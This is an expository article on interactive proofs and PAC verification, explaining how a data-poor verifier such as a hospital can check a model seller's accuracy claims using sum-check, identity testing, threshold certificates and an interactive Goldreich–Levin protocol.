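# Interactive proofs and PAC verification of claims about machine-learning models

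## Interactive proofs, PAC learning and hardness assumptions

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a strong party, which may be dishonest, tries to convince a weaker party that a claim is true. Computer scientists have studied interactive proofs since the 1980s, at first for mathematical claims. More recently, some have turned to machine learning, where the claim is about a trained model and the weaker party lacks the data or computing power to train its own.

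Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, and the seller claims it is right 80% of the time. To check this claim, the hospital needs to run the model on only about 740 labelled scans, picked at random from its own patients. With probability at least 95%, the measured accuracy will be within five percentage points of the true accuracy. But the hospital cannot tell from this score whether a much better model is possible. The scans may be so ambiguous that no model of this kind gets past 81%, or a competent trainer might have reached 95%. The obvious way to find out is to train a second model for comparison, which the hospital cannot afford.

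*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) describes a client in this position and explains why the general cryptographic tools for outsourced computing are not enough. Those tools can establish that the seller ran the promised training program, but not that the training data were sound, and even a program run faithfully on good data may produce a poor model. The client therefore needs a proof about the model itself, however it was trained. Proving that a model comes close to the best of its kind is called PAC verification, and it draws on the theories of proofs and learning.

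### Provers and verifiers

The strong party is called the *prover* and the weak one the *verifier*. In the most familiar kind of proof, the prover sends a single message. For example, to prove that a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines) contains a closed route that visits every point exactly once, the prover sends the route, and the verifier checks that each step follows a line. The class NP consists of problems whose true instances have short certificates like this route.

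Interactive proofs let the verifier toss coins and ask questions that depend on earlier answers, in exchange for a small chance of error. In the usual definition, which appears for instance in *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026), the verifier is a randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length. The prover can be any function from the conversation so far to the next message. *Completeness* requires that for a true claim, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. *Soundness* requires that for a false claim, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability greater than 1/3.

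In a classic example, the prover claims that two graphs differ, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. This claim has no obvious one-message proof. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, randomly renames its points and sends the result to the prover, who must say which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are the same up to renaming, the result gives no information about the coin toss, so any prover, however powerful, is right only half the time.

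An error of one half is too large for most purposes, but repetition reduces it. If the verifier plays the game 20 times with fresh coins and rejects at the first wrong answer, it accepts a false claim with probability 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Where an honest prover can also fail by chance, as the 2/3 in the definition allows, the verifier takes a majority vote over the runs. The chance of a wrong verdict after k runs is then at most e^(−k/18), so 250 runs bring it below one in a million. A cheating prover gains nothing by adapting to earlier runs, because the soundness condition covers every strategy and the coins are new each time. The constants 2/3 and 1/3 are a convention, since repetition can make the error as small as needed.

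### IP = PSPACE and the cost of an honest prover

The class IP contains every problem that has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier and one prover. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP and seems to be much larger. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide which player can force a win in a board game with a polynomial limit on the number of moves. A winning strategy has to answer every line of play, so writing it out would generally take exponential length. A polynomial-time verifier can still check a claim about who wins by questioning a prover.

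Half of the theorem is fairly easy to prove. Given a verifier, an algorithm can search the tree of all possible conversations, averaging over the verifier's coin flips and taking the best reply at each of the prover's turns. This gives the highest acceptance probability any prover can reach, and it needs only polynomial memory.

The other half builds on a technique of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, the sum-check protocol. In its simplest form the prover claims that a certain polynomial g in n variables, computed modulo a large prime p, adds up to C over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The protocol removes one variable per round:

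1. The prover sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, which should be the sum of g over all settings of the other variables.
2. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and at 1 add up to C.
3. The verifier picks a random number r below p and fixes the first variable to r. The polynomial's value at r becomes the new C, and the prover must now defend a sum over n − 1 variables.

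After n rounds, only one value of g remains to be checked, and the verifier computes it without help. If the original C was false, the correct polynomial would fail the check in step 2, so a cheating prover has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree at most m agree on at most m points, so for a random r the prover's next claim is also false, except with probability at most m/p. Over the whole protocol, the verifier accepts a false C with probability at most nm/p, which is about one in 10¹⁶ for 100 variables, degree 3 and a prime near 2⁶¹. Shamir's proof extends the method to the nested sums and products that PSPACE problems require.

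The verifier does little work in this protocol, but the prover has to add up exponentially many terms. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, report that the prover in the classical construction needs 2^Ω(S log S) steps for a computation that uses memory S, which can be far more than the computation itself took. This was acceptable when the prover was a theoretical device with unlimited computing power, but a company that sells models has a finite budget.

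*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first published in shorter form in 2008) therefore required the honest prover to run in polynomial time as well. Proof systems that meet this requirement are called *doubly efficient*. The verifier must also be much faster than the computation it checks, since otherwise it could solve the problem without the prover. For a Boolean circuit of size S and depth D with a suitably compact description, the paper's prover runs in time polynomial in S. The verifier's running time is roughly proportional to the input length multiplied by a polynomial in D and log S. The saving is large when the circuit is shallow, meaning that the computation splits well into parallel parts.

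Doubly efficient proofs are harder to build for deep computations. In June 2026 Chen and colleagues extended double efficiency to every computation that uses polynomial memory and time T = n^O(log n), where n is the input length. The previous limit on T was n^O(√(log n / log log n)). Their verifier's running time is polynomial in the memory and in 2^√(log T), and the latter is no longer polynomial in n once T grows beyond n^O(log n). PSPACE also contains problems whose known algorithms take exponential time, so the full theorem still has no doubly efficient version.

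Double efficiency limits only the honest prover. The definition in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) requires soundness even against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power.

### Loss, hypothesis classes and the price of learning

In all these protocols both parties know the input, which is either a graph or a circuit and the numbers fed into it. The hospital's problem has no such input, because it depends on how the model does on future patients, and the hospital can learn about those patients only by sampling. The population of patients is an *oracle* here, meaning a source of answers that an algorithm can consult but not inspect.

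The standard theory for this setting is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It assumes an unknown probability distribution 𝒟 over pairs (x, y), where x might be a scan and y its correct label, 0 or 1. The *loss* of a prediction rule h is the probability that h gets a fresh example from 𝒟 wrong, L(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]. A model that is 80% accurate has loss 0.2. A *hypothesis class* H is the set of rules under consideration, such as all decision trees up to some size, or every function that one neural network can compute as its weights vary. L(H) is the lowest loss that rules in H can reach or get arbitrarily close to (the infimum).

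A learner receives examples from 𝒟 and succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a rule h with

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

In *agnostic learning* this has to work for every distribution, without assuming that any rule in H fits the data well. This is the realistic case, and it makes the hospital's question hard. The hospital can estimate the left-hand side from a few hundred scans, but L(H) on the right depends on every rule in the class, including those nobody has trained.

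How much data learning takes depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size d of the largest set of points that rules in H can label in every possible way. Consider rules of the form "diseased if the measurement exceeds t". They can give a single point either label. Given two points, no such rule calls the smaller one diseased and the larger one healthy, so d = 1. For straight lines that divide a plane, d = 3. The classical theorem, which Goldwasser and colleagues restate in the 2020 paper on machine learning, is that agnostic learning takes a number of random examples of order

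(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

This many examples suffice for every distribution, and for the worst distributions no learner can succeed with substantially fewer. For a class with d = 1,000,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 400 million, up to a constant factor. The hospital's 740 scans gave the same precision for a single rule. Nearly all of the difference comes from d, because a learner that picks the best-looking rule needs data on which no rule in the class looks much better than it is. Raising the confidence requires relatively few extra examples, since δ enters only through its logarithm.

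The kind of data matters as well as the amount. With *random examples*, the learner takes whatever labelled pairs the distribution produces, as a hospital does when it works from past records. With *membership queries*, or *queries* for short, the learner chooses an input x and receives its label. It can then change one feature, hold the rest fixed and see whether the label changes. Random examples seldom include two inputs that differ in only one feature. Queries are usually harder to obtain, because someone has to label each input the learner chooses. A verifier may therefore have fewer examples than the prover, or may have only random examples when the prover can make queries.

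### Hardness assumptions and reductions

VC dimension indicates how much data learning requires, but not how much computing time. A few hundred examples may be enough to identify the best rule in a class, even when every known method of finding it would take longer than the age of the universe. Researchers mostly cannot yet determine whether a faster method exists, so they work from *hardness assumptions*, which are unproved statements that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem.

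Cryptographers apply hardness assumptions through *reductions*. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan's MIT lecture course *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) describes the method in four steps: define the task, specify what the adversary can do, build a solution, and prove that it is secure if the assumption holds. The proof is a reduction. It shows how to turn any adversary that breaks the solution into an algorithm for the hard problem, so no such adversary exists if the problem is hard. Reductions can also yield impossibility results, by showing that anyone who accomplished a task could solve the hard problem. Both kinds of result depend on the assumption being true.

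Five assumptions matter most for the verification of learned models. The most basic is that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time algorithm can invert on random inputs with more than a negligible chance of success. A standard candidate is cubing a number modulo the product of two large secret primes. One-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom generators and secret-key encryption. A proof that they exist would also prove that P differs from NP, which helps explain why their existence is still an assumption.

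In *learning parity with noise* (LPN), the task is to recover a secret string s of d bits from random examples. Each example consists of a random d-bit string a and a label, which is 1 if a and s both have a 1 in an odd number of positions and 0 otherwise. Each label is flipped with some fixed probability below 1/2. If no labels were flipped, Gaussian elimination would recover s from slightly more than d examples. The noisy data still determine s, but the errors accumulate as elimination combines the equations. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability once d is large. Learning theory often uses LPN as evidence that a class cannot be learned efficiently from random examples alone.

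*Learning with errors* (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, replaces bits with integers modulo q. The solver sees a random matrix A and the vector As + e, where s is the secret and e is a vector of small errors. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) states both forms of the assumption. The first is that no efficient algorithm, classical or quantum, can find s. The second is that no such algorithm can distinguish As + e from a uniformly random vector.

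LWE has firmer support than LPN. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) describes LWE's main attraction, a reduction from worst case to average case. Anyone who could solve random LWE instances could also approximate standard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on their hardest instances. The known reductions for LPN are much weaker, and according to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) they fall well short of the hardness that public-key encryption needs. The hardness of LWE is still a conjecture, though. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems with extra algebraic structure, including some structured versions of LWE, in time n^O(log n) when the rank parameter is fixed. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026),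 the company reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind behind plain LWE.

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of equal size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The assumption is that an efficient scrambler exists. Unlike the other assumptions, this one asserts that a tool can be built, and it would hold even if P equalled NP. Recent constructions do rely on hardness assumptions, and *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) identifies a sparse variant of LPN as a key ingredient.

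*Collision-resistant hashing* compresses long strings to short digests. There are more strings than digests, so some strings must share a digest. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm finds two strings that do.

### Proofs and arguments

The soundness of a proof system can depend on a hardness assumption, such as the assumption that no efficient algorithm can find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. In some proof formats, the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen places in a very long written proof. These formats work only if the prover cannot change the proof after learning which places the verifier wants to see. In a construction that goes back to Joe Kilian, the prover first sends a short digest of the whole proof, built as a tree of hashes so that the prover can later reveal any single place and show that it matches the digest. A prover that revealed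 two different values for the same place would have produced a collision. Any efficient cheating prover would therefore provide an efficient way to find collisions, which the assumption rules out.

A prover with unlimited time could find collisions by brute force and use them to convince the verifier of a false claim. Kilian's construction is therefore an *argument system*, where soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power and only if the assumption is true. In a strict interactive proof, soundness holds against every prover and needs no assumption. The benefit of accepting the weaker guarantee is mostly a shorter exchange. In *Delegating Computation*, for instance, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum convert their many-round proof for shallow circuits into an argument with one question and one answer. Its soundness also depends on private information retrieval, a cryptographic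 tool that lets a client fetch a database entry without revealing which one.

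## PAC verification as first defined, 2020–2021

PAC verification is an interactive proof in the strict sense, because its soundness holds against every prover without any hardness assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues posted the definition in September 2020 and presented it in January 2021 at ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference. They mainly want to save data, and secondarily computing time.

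### The definition

The prover and the verifier both know the hypothesis class H but not the distribution 𝒟. Each has its own oracle. In the simplest case, both oracles supply random labelled examples from 𝒟, but the prover may have a more powerful oracle that answers queries. The two parties exchange messages, and then the verifier outputs either a rule h or "reject". Usually the prover first proposes a rule, and the verifier outputs that rule if the rest of the conversation supports it.

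The definition uses a margin ε, a permitted failure probability δ and a slack factor α, which is at least 1. A class H is *α-PAC verifiable* for a family of distributions if some verifier V and some honest prover P meet two conditions, for every 𝒟 in the family and all positive ε and δ:

- *Completeness.* When V talks to P, Pr[h ≠ reject and L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.
- *Soundness.* When V talks to any prover P′ whatsoever, Pr[h ≠ reject and L(h) > α·L(H) + ε] ≤ δ.

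With α = 1, the inequality for L(h) is the one agnostic learning requires. A larger α weakens this requirement. If the best rule in the class has a loss of 10%, then α = 2 lets the verifier accept a model with a loss of up to 20% plus ε.

Soundness requires only that the verifier rarely end up with a bad rule, so a prover may lie throughout and still have a good rule accepted. If a hospital sets δ to 0.05, it ends up with a model worse than the bound at most 5% of the time, whatever the seller does.

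The prover P′ may have unlimited computing power. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) states that its strategy may also depend on 𝒟, so a cheating seller may know the patient population perfectly. The definition does not rely on ciphers, which such a seller could break. The only things the seller does not know at the outset are the verifier's coin tosses and the examples the verifier drew, so the verifier's protection has to come from these.

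The honest prover, however, must be efficient. Goldwasser and colleagues require both parties' sample sizes and running times to be polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and quantities such as the VC dimension. Earlier work by Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur on proofs about distributions assumed that the honest prover knew the distribution completely, which no real company does.

A verifier with enough data could meet both conditions by ignoring the prover and learning H on its own. A protocol is therefore of interest only if the verifier needs much less data than learning takes, or data that is easier to obtain. The 2020 paper gives an example of each. A protocol based on Fourier analysis lets a verifier with only random examples check what the prover learned through queries. Another protocol, for a much simpler class built out of thresholds, lets the verifier use less data than it would need to learn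 the class.

### Why a faithful training run is not enough

Proofs of execution, the general tools for outsourced computing, can show that h = A(S), where A is a training program and S is a data set on which both parties agree. But the hospital wants to know whether L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, which depends on 𝒟, and the equation h = A(S) does not include 𝒟.

The equation can therefore hold even if the data were unsuitable or the training went badly. For example, a neural network can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though far better weights exist. Goldwasser and colleagues want the verifier to reject such a model even if it was computed correctly. Conversely, a model that passes PAC verification may come from any program or from a lucky guess.

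### The easy case and the hard case

Verification is easy when some rule in H makes no errors, so that L(H) = 0. The verifier then only has to check that L(h) is at most ε, which it can do by running the model on test examples. It accepts if the model gets at most a fraction 9ε/10 of them wrong. With order 1/ε² examples, the measured error rate is within ε/10 of the true one with probability at least 9/10, so the verifier usually accepts a model with a loss of at most 8ε/10 and usually rejects one with a loss above ε.

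This number does not depend on the VC dimension d. Learning the class takes at least order d/ε examples, so the gap between learning and verifying grows without limit as d increases. The same test works if the verifier knows only that L(H) is at most ε/2.

Without such knowledge, L(H) is unknown, so a loss of 15% may be excellent or very poor for the class. PAC verification differs from checking a model's evaluation, the subject of *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), because it requires a comparison with a whole class.

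Upper bounds on L(H) are easy to prove, since a single rule with a loss of 12% shows that L(H) is at most 12%. A lower bound is harder because it must hold for every rule in H. It resembles the claim that a graph has no closed route visiting every point exactly once, and nobody knows how to give a short certificate of that claim for every such graph. A dishonest seller also has an incentive to exaggerate L(H), because a high value makes a mediocre model look good.

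Once the verifier has a trustworthy estimate of L(H), it can check a proposed rule h by comparing that estimate with an estimate of L(h). *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), by Tom Gur and colleagues, gives the procedure for α = 1. An honest prover proposes a rule whose loss is within ε/3 of the best. The verifier estimates L(h) and L(H) to within ε/6 each and accepts if the estimates differ by at most 2ε/3. An honest proposal passes because the true gap is at most ε/3 and the two estimation errors add at most another ε/3. If h is more than ε worse than the best rule, the estimates differ by more than ε − ε/3 = 2ε/3, and the verifier rejects.

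Goldwasser and colleagues also see a use for PAC verification in checking scientific claims that no better predictive rule exists. Suppose a study finds that accordion players get a certain cancer more often than other people. If accordion players tend to be old, age may explain the finding. Researchers who control for age and still report the link claim, in effect, that no rule with more weight on age and less on the accordion predicts the cancer better. Similarly, a geneticist who reports that no variant on a certain chromosome is linked to a disease claims, in effect, that a rule that ignores the chromosome predicts the disease about as well as any rule based on one of its variants. A protocol that checked such claims with less data than the original study used would be cheaper than a full replication. Goldwasser and colleagues hope for such a protocol but do not yet have a practical one.

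### A certificate for one threshold

For some classes the prover can send a *certificate of loss*, a string that helps the verifier confirm that L(H) is large. The prover then sends a single message containing a rule h, the certificate and the loss that the certificate is supposed to establish. The verifier tests h on examples and uses the certificate to check that no rule in H does much better.

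Take the class of thresholds on a measurement between 0 and 1. The threshold rule at t labels a patient diseased if the measurement is at least t, and healthy otherwise. Suppose the seller points out two groups of patients:

- Diseased patients with a measurement below 0.4 make up 15% of the population.
- Healthy patients with a measurement of 0.6 or more make up another 15%.

Every threshold mislabels at least 15% of patients. A threshold of 0.4 or above wrongly labels everyone in the low group healthy, and one below 0.4 wrongly labels everyone in the high group diseased.

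The argument covers infinitely many thresholds, but the hospital has to check only two proportions. About 5,500 labelled scans are enough to measure both to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. If both come out at 15%, the hospital can conclude that every threshold has a loss of at least 13%.

In general, the certificate is a pair of cut-offs a ≤ b with a claimed loss ℓ. A is the set of diseased patients below a, and B is the set of healthy patients at b or above. If |Pr(A) − ℓ| + |Pr(B) − ℓ| ≤ η, then L(H) ≥ ℓ − η. Checking this condition takes on the order of log(1/δ)/η² examples.

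### Where the factor 2 comes from

A true certificate of this kind can understate the best loss. For example, two hospitals might have patients whose measurements are all either below 0.4 or at least 0.6, with healthy and diseased patients evenly mixed within each range.

| | Measurement below 0.4 | Measurement 0.6 or above | Loss of the threshold at 0.5 | Lowest loss of any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
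| Hospital 1 | 35% healthy, 15% diseased | 15% healthy, 35% diseased | 30% | 30% |
| Hospital 2 | 15% diseased | 15% healthy, 70% diseased | 30% | 15% (label everyone diseased) |

The certificate with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 is true at both hospitals. At hospital 1, an honest seller has found the best threshold, with a loss of 30%, but can certify only 15%. Moving the cut-offs to enlarge one of the two groups shrinks the other. To accept this seller, a verifier has to tolerate a loss of twice the certified value. It will then also accept the threshold at 0.5 at hospital 2, where another threshold makes half as many errors. The protocol therefore achieves only α = 2.

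It never gets worse than a factor of 2, because an honest prover can always certify half the best loss. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by starting from the best threshold t, with loss ℓ. Its errors are the diseased patients below t and the healthy ones from t upwards. If each group has weight ℓ/2, then a = b = t will do. Otherwise, suppose the diseased group is the heavier one. The prover lowers a until the diseased patients below it weigh exactly ℓ/2. Between a and t there must be at least as many healthy patients as diseased ones, since otherwise the threshold at a would beat t. The prover can therefore lower b as well, without passing a, until the healthy patients from b upwards also weigh ℓ/2. (If many patients share exactly the same measurement, the cut-offs have to split them, which takes some extra bookkeeping.)

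Verification has no advantage for the hospital in the case of a single threshold, because the class of single thresholds has VC dimension 1 and the hospital could find a good one itself with about as many examples as the check requires.

### Many thresholds and identity testing

Suppose the hospital sorts its patients into d groups, for example by age and type of scanner, and allows each group its own cut-off. The class of *multi-thresholds* has this form, with the interval from 0 to d divided into d unit intervals and one threshold in each. Its VC dimension is d, so agnostic learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples. A certificate for this class lists a pair of cut-offs and a claimed loss for each group, and the claimed losses add up to ℓ.

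Measuring all 2d proportions separately would take about as many examples as learning. The prover has already stated them, so the verifier only has to check whether the list as a whole is right. The certificate divides the labelled patients into 2d + 1 cells, two for each group and one for everybody else, and the claimed proportions form a probability distribution over these cells. The verifier draws patients, notes each one's cell, and decides whether the cells follow the claimed distribution or one that is far from it, a task known as *identity testing*. Distance here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

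Identity testing over n cells takes only about √n examples, because the verifier can count coincidences, which are pairs of patients in the same cell. Suppose the prover claims that 10,000 cells are equally likely, but half of them are empty and the other half are twice as likely as claimed. Two random patients then share a cell with probability 1/5,000 instead of 1/10,000. A sample of 100 patients contains 4,950 pairs, so the verifier can expect only about one coincidence. A sample of 1,000 contains about 500,000 pairs, so the verifier can expect 100 coincidences instead of the 50 expected if the claim were true. Those 1,000 patients occupy at most a tenth of the cells, too few to estimate the individual weights. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so the sample has to grow only with √n. Claimed distributions with unequal weights need a more careful test, but the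 order of growth is the same.

Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε, the verifier needs about √d examples, while a learner needs about d. For d = 10,000, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000.

The verifier's full sample bound, of order √d · log d · log(1/δ)/ε⁶, grows faster as ε shrinks than the d/ε² bound for learning. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million and 1/ε² is a hundred, so the verifier needs less data than learning only when d exceeds roughly 100 million, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues expected a better identity tester to reduce the ε⁶ to ε².

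The honest prover also needs far more data than a learner. The tester may reject a claimed distribution that is only slightly off, and the error it is guaranteed to tolerate shrinks as d grows, so the prover draws about d³/ε⁴ examples to be precise enough. Ignoring ε, that is a trillion examples for d = 10,000, while 10,000 would be enough for learning. The number is polynomial, as the definition requires, but no supplier of medical software could collect that much data.

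Later protocols rely even more on identity testing, and they avoid the factor 2. Shafer outlines the idea in the lecture slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026). The prover sends an approximate description of the whole distribution, divided into about d/ε cells, and the verifier tests it with on the order of √(d/ε)/ε² = √d/ε^2.5 examples. If the description passes, the verifier can compute from it how well the best rule does, so it does not need a certificate that understates the loss. Mutreja and Shafer proved that this works for rules that label a union of d intervals 1 and everything else 0.

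Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, achieve the optimal bound of √d/ε² for the same class. Their verifier checks only for differences between the described and true distributions that would change the loss of some rule in H, because other differences don't affect the claim. With this bound, the advantage over learning no longer depends on ε. They also prove a partial converse: a verification protocol for H yields an identity tester that is lenient about differences that don't affect the loss of any rule in H.

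### What the prover contributes

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for multi-thresholds, the verifier needs fewer examples because of the prover's help. The slack α = 2 alone doesn't explain the reduction, since learning with the same slack but no prover takes at least order d/log d examples. The verifier also couldn't achieve it by estimating L(H) from its own examples and relying on the prover only for h. Without a prover, even deciding whether L(H) lies below one constant or above a larger one takes at least order d/log d examples.

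The proof starts from a known hard problem. An urn holds balls of up to d colours, and each colour present makes up at least 1/d of the balls. Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved that telling whether few or many of the d colours are present requires at least order d/log d draws. The problem is hard because a colour that has not been drawn may still be in the urn.

One can use the urn to construct a population of patients in d groups. Group i contains diseased patients with low measurements, whose weight is half the share of colour i in the urn, and healthy patients with high measurements, whose weight is 1/(2d). Any threshold for the group misclassifies at least one of these two sets, and the best threshold misclassifies only the lighter one. This adds nothing to the error if colour i is absent and 1/(2d) if it is present. L(H) is therefore the number of colours present divided by 2d,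 so anyone who could estimate L(H) from few examples could also count the colours from few draws.

A learner with slack 2 would be just as useful for counting. If L(H) is at most 1/8, the learner's rule has a loss of at most 1/4 + ε. If L(H) is at least 3/8, every rule has a loss of at least 3/8. For small ε, a few test examples are enough to distinguish these cases.

A prover can give the verifier a complete list of the colours present and their shares. The verifier can test this list with about √d draws, far fewer than it would need to compile the list itself.

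### A class for which verification saves nothing

For some classes, a prover can reduce the number of random examples the verifier needs by at most a logarithmic factor. For each large d, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class whose VC dimension is at most of order d log d. Learning this class takes about d log d random examples, and the verifier needs order d whatever the prover does.

The domain has n = 2d² points, which is 200 million for d = 10,000. The class is a large random selection of rules that each label exactly half of the points 1 and the rest 0. In the hard case the correct label is 1 everywhere, so each rule is wrong on exactly the points it labels 0, and the best rule is the one whose zeros have the least total weight under 𝒟. The verifier has to learn enough about 𝒟 to recognise such a low-weight set of points.

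If 𝒟 is uniform over the whole domain, every rule has a loss of 1/2, and by completeness the verifier must accept some rule from the honest prover. Now suppose instead that 𝒟 is uniform over the n/2 points that a secret rule f from the class labels 1, so that f has zero loss. A verifier with far fewer than √n examples will probably never see the same point twice. Since f is one of a great many random rules, the verifier's sample looks just like a sample from the whole domain. A cheating prover can therefore behave as if 𝒟 were uniform over the whole domain, and the verifier will again accept some rule h.

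This h would have to be good for f, but the same sample fits other secret rules, such as g, equally well. The construction ensures that any two rules in the class share at most 3n/8 of the points they label 1. If h had a loss of at most ε under both f and g, then f and g would share at least n/2 − εn such points, which is more than 3n/8 when ε is below 1/8. So h is bad for at least one of them, and the verifier has accepted a bad rule. Coincidences, which begin to appear at about √n examples, explain this result too. The domain has order d² points, so √n is of order d.

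The lower bound holds even if the prover can make queries, but it depends on verification being *proper*, meaning that the verifier may output only rules from H. Otherwise, the prover could send the rule that labels every point 1, and the verifier could use order log(1/δ)/ε² examples to confirm that this rule makes almost no errors. This makes the example somewhat artificial. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how many examples non-proper verification needs when no function fits the labels perfectly.

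The verifier thus needs about √d examples for multi-thresholds and about d for the random class. Mutreja and Shafer later showed that no class can be verified with fewer than about √d. VC dimension does not distinguish the two classes, and Goldwasser and colleagues said that a main goal for later work was to find a quantity that does.

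## Verifying from random examples what is learned with queries

For multi-thresholds, the verifier needs fewer examples than a learner does. For other classes, the verifier can use random examples to check what the prover learned with queries. Suppose the hospital describes each patient by n yes-or-no findings. The seller employs specialists who will label any combination of findings, including invented ones, while the hospital has only its past records. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the hospital can check the seller's work if the hypothesis class consists of functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients.

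### Fourier coefficients of a three-bit function

Let f label each string of n bits 0 or 1, with these labels written as +1 and −1 respectively. For a set T of positions, the parity χ_T(x) is +1 if x has an even number of 1s in T and −1 if it has an odd number. The *Fourier coefficient* of f at T is the average of f(x)·χ_T(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs, which equals the fraction of inputs on which f and χ_T agree minus the fraction on which they differ. If all inputs are equally likely, using χ_T to predict the labels therefore gives a loss of (1 − coefficient)/2.

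Take the majority vote of three bits, which has eight coefficients:

| Set T | Inputs on which majority and parity agree | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2} or {3} | 6 of 8 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 of 8 | −1/2 |
| the empty set or any pair | 4 of 8 | 0 |

The coefficients determine the function, so majority equals ½χ₁ + ½χ₂ + ½χ₃ − ½χ₁₂₃. On the input 110, for instance, the four parities are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and the formula gives −1, the code for label 1. By Parseval's identity, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1 for every function with values ±1, so at most 1/τ² coefficients can have absolute value τ or more.

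A function is *t-sparse* if at most t of its coefficients are nonzero. Majority on three bits is 4-sparse, and shallow decision trees are also sparse. To learn a function that is close to sparse, it is enough to find and estimate its large coefficients. Later work on removing planted flaws from models uses the same expansion.

### Where learning parity with noise comes in

The verifier can easily estimate one coefficient by averaging f(x)·χ_T(x) over 2 ln(2/δ)/λ² random examples. The estimate is within λ of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. About 3,000 examples give a precision of 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever n is.

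Estimating all the coefficients takes too much computation, because there are 2ⁿ of them, one for each set T. The same examples can be used for every T, and for n = 100, about 58,000 are enough to estimate every coefficient to within 0.05. But the computation would have to go through about 10³⁰ sets.

Learning parity with noise (LPN) is the simplest case of this search. If the labels follow the parity on a secret set S and 10% of them are flipped at random, the coefficient at S is about 0.8 and all the others are close to 0. The LPN assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm finds S from random examples. LPN flips labels afresh in each example, whereas f is a fixed function here, but a learner cannot distinguish the two cases because it practically never receives the same input twice among the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

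Queries make the search easy. Flipping bit i of an input changes a parity's label exactly when i belongs to S, so a learner can query x with and without bit i flipped and compare the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the comparison gives the right answer at least 80% of the time, and a majority vote over many x shows whether i is in S. The learner needs n majority votes instead of 2ⁿ estimates.

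The comparison can fail when more than 25% of the labels are wrong, since each vote relies on two labels and the errors may not be random. In 1989, Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin solved this with an algorithm that queries only the flipped input and guesses the parity's value at x itself. It guesses the values at a few strings and derives the values at many others by addition.

### The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol

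The verifier cannot make the queries this algorithm needs, so it asks the prover for the labels. The prover could instead send a list of the large coefficients, and the verifier could estimate each one. That would expose false entries but not omissions. For example, a seller whose model has a loss of 30% could leave out a parity with a loss of 10%.

Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol has many rounds. The numbers below are for n = 100 and a search for all coefficients of size at least τ = 0.1.

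1. The verifier draws m random labelled examples, where m is about log₂(40n/τ⁴), here 26. It secretly picks a position i\* and flips that bit in each of the m inputs. All possible sums of the resulting strings, taken bit by bit modulo 2, form a set H of up to 2ᵐ strings. The verifier sends a random basis of H, from which the prover can rebuild H but cannot tell which strings the verifier started from.
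2. For every string in H and every position i, the prover flips bit i and reports the label of the result. That makes about 6.7 billion labels.
3. The verifier checks the labels it already has. Flipping bit i\* a second time restores its original examples, so their labels must be among the answers. It rejects if any of them is wrong.
4. The verifier tries every possible guess for the values of the unknown parity on the basis strings. Each guess fixes the parity's value on all of H. For each position i, every x in H then casts a vote: i belongs to T if the guessed value at x differs from the reported label at x with bit i flipped. The majority decides, and the resulting set T goes on a list. The complement of T goes on the list too, which takes care of negative coefficients.

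For any given parity, one of the guesses is right. Under that guess, a vote is correct whenever f agrees with the parity at the flipped input. For a coefficient of 0.1, this happens on 55% of inputs, and H is large enough for the majority to be correct for all n positions. With an honest prover, a round lists every large coefficient with probability at least 1/2. The wrong guesses add irrelevant sets to the list, but these do no harm because the verifier later estimates each coefficient itself.

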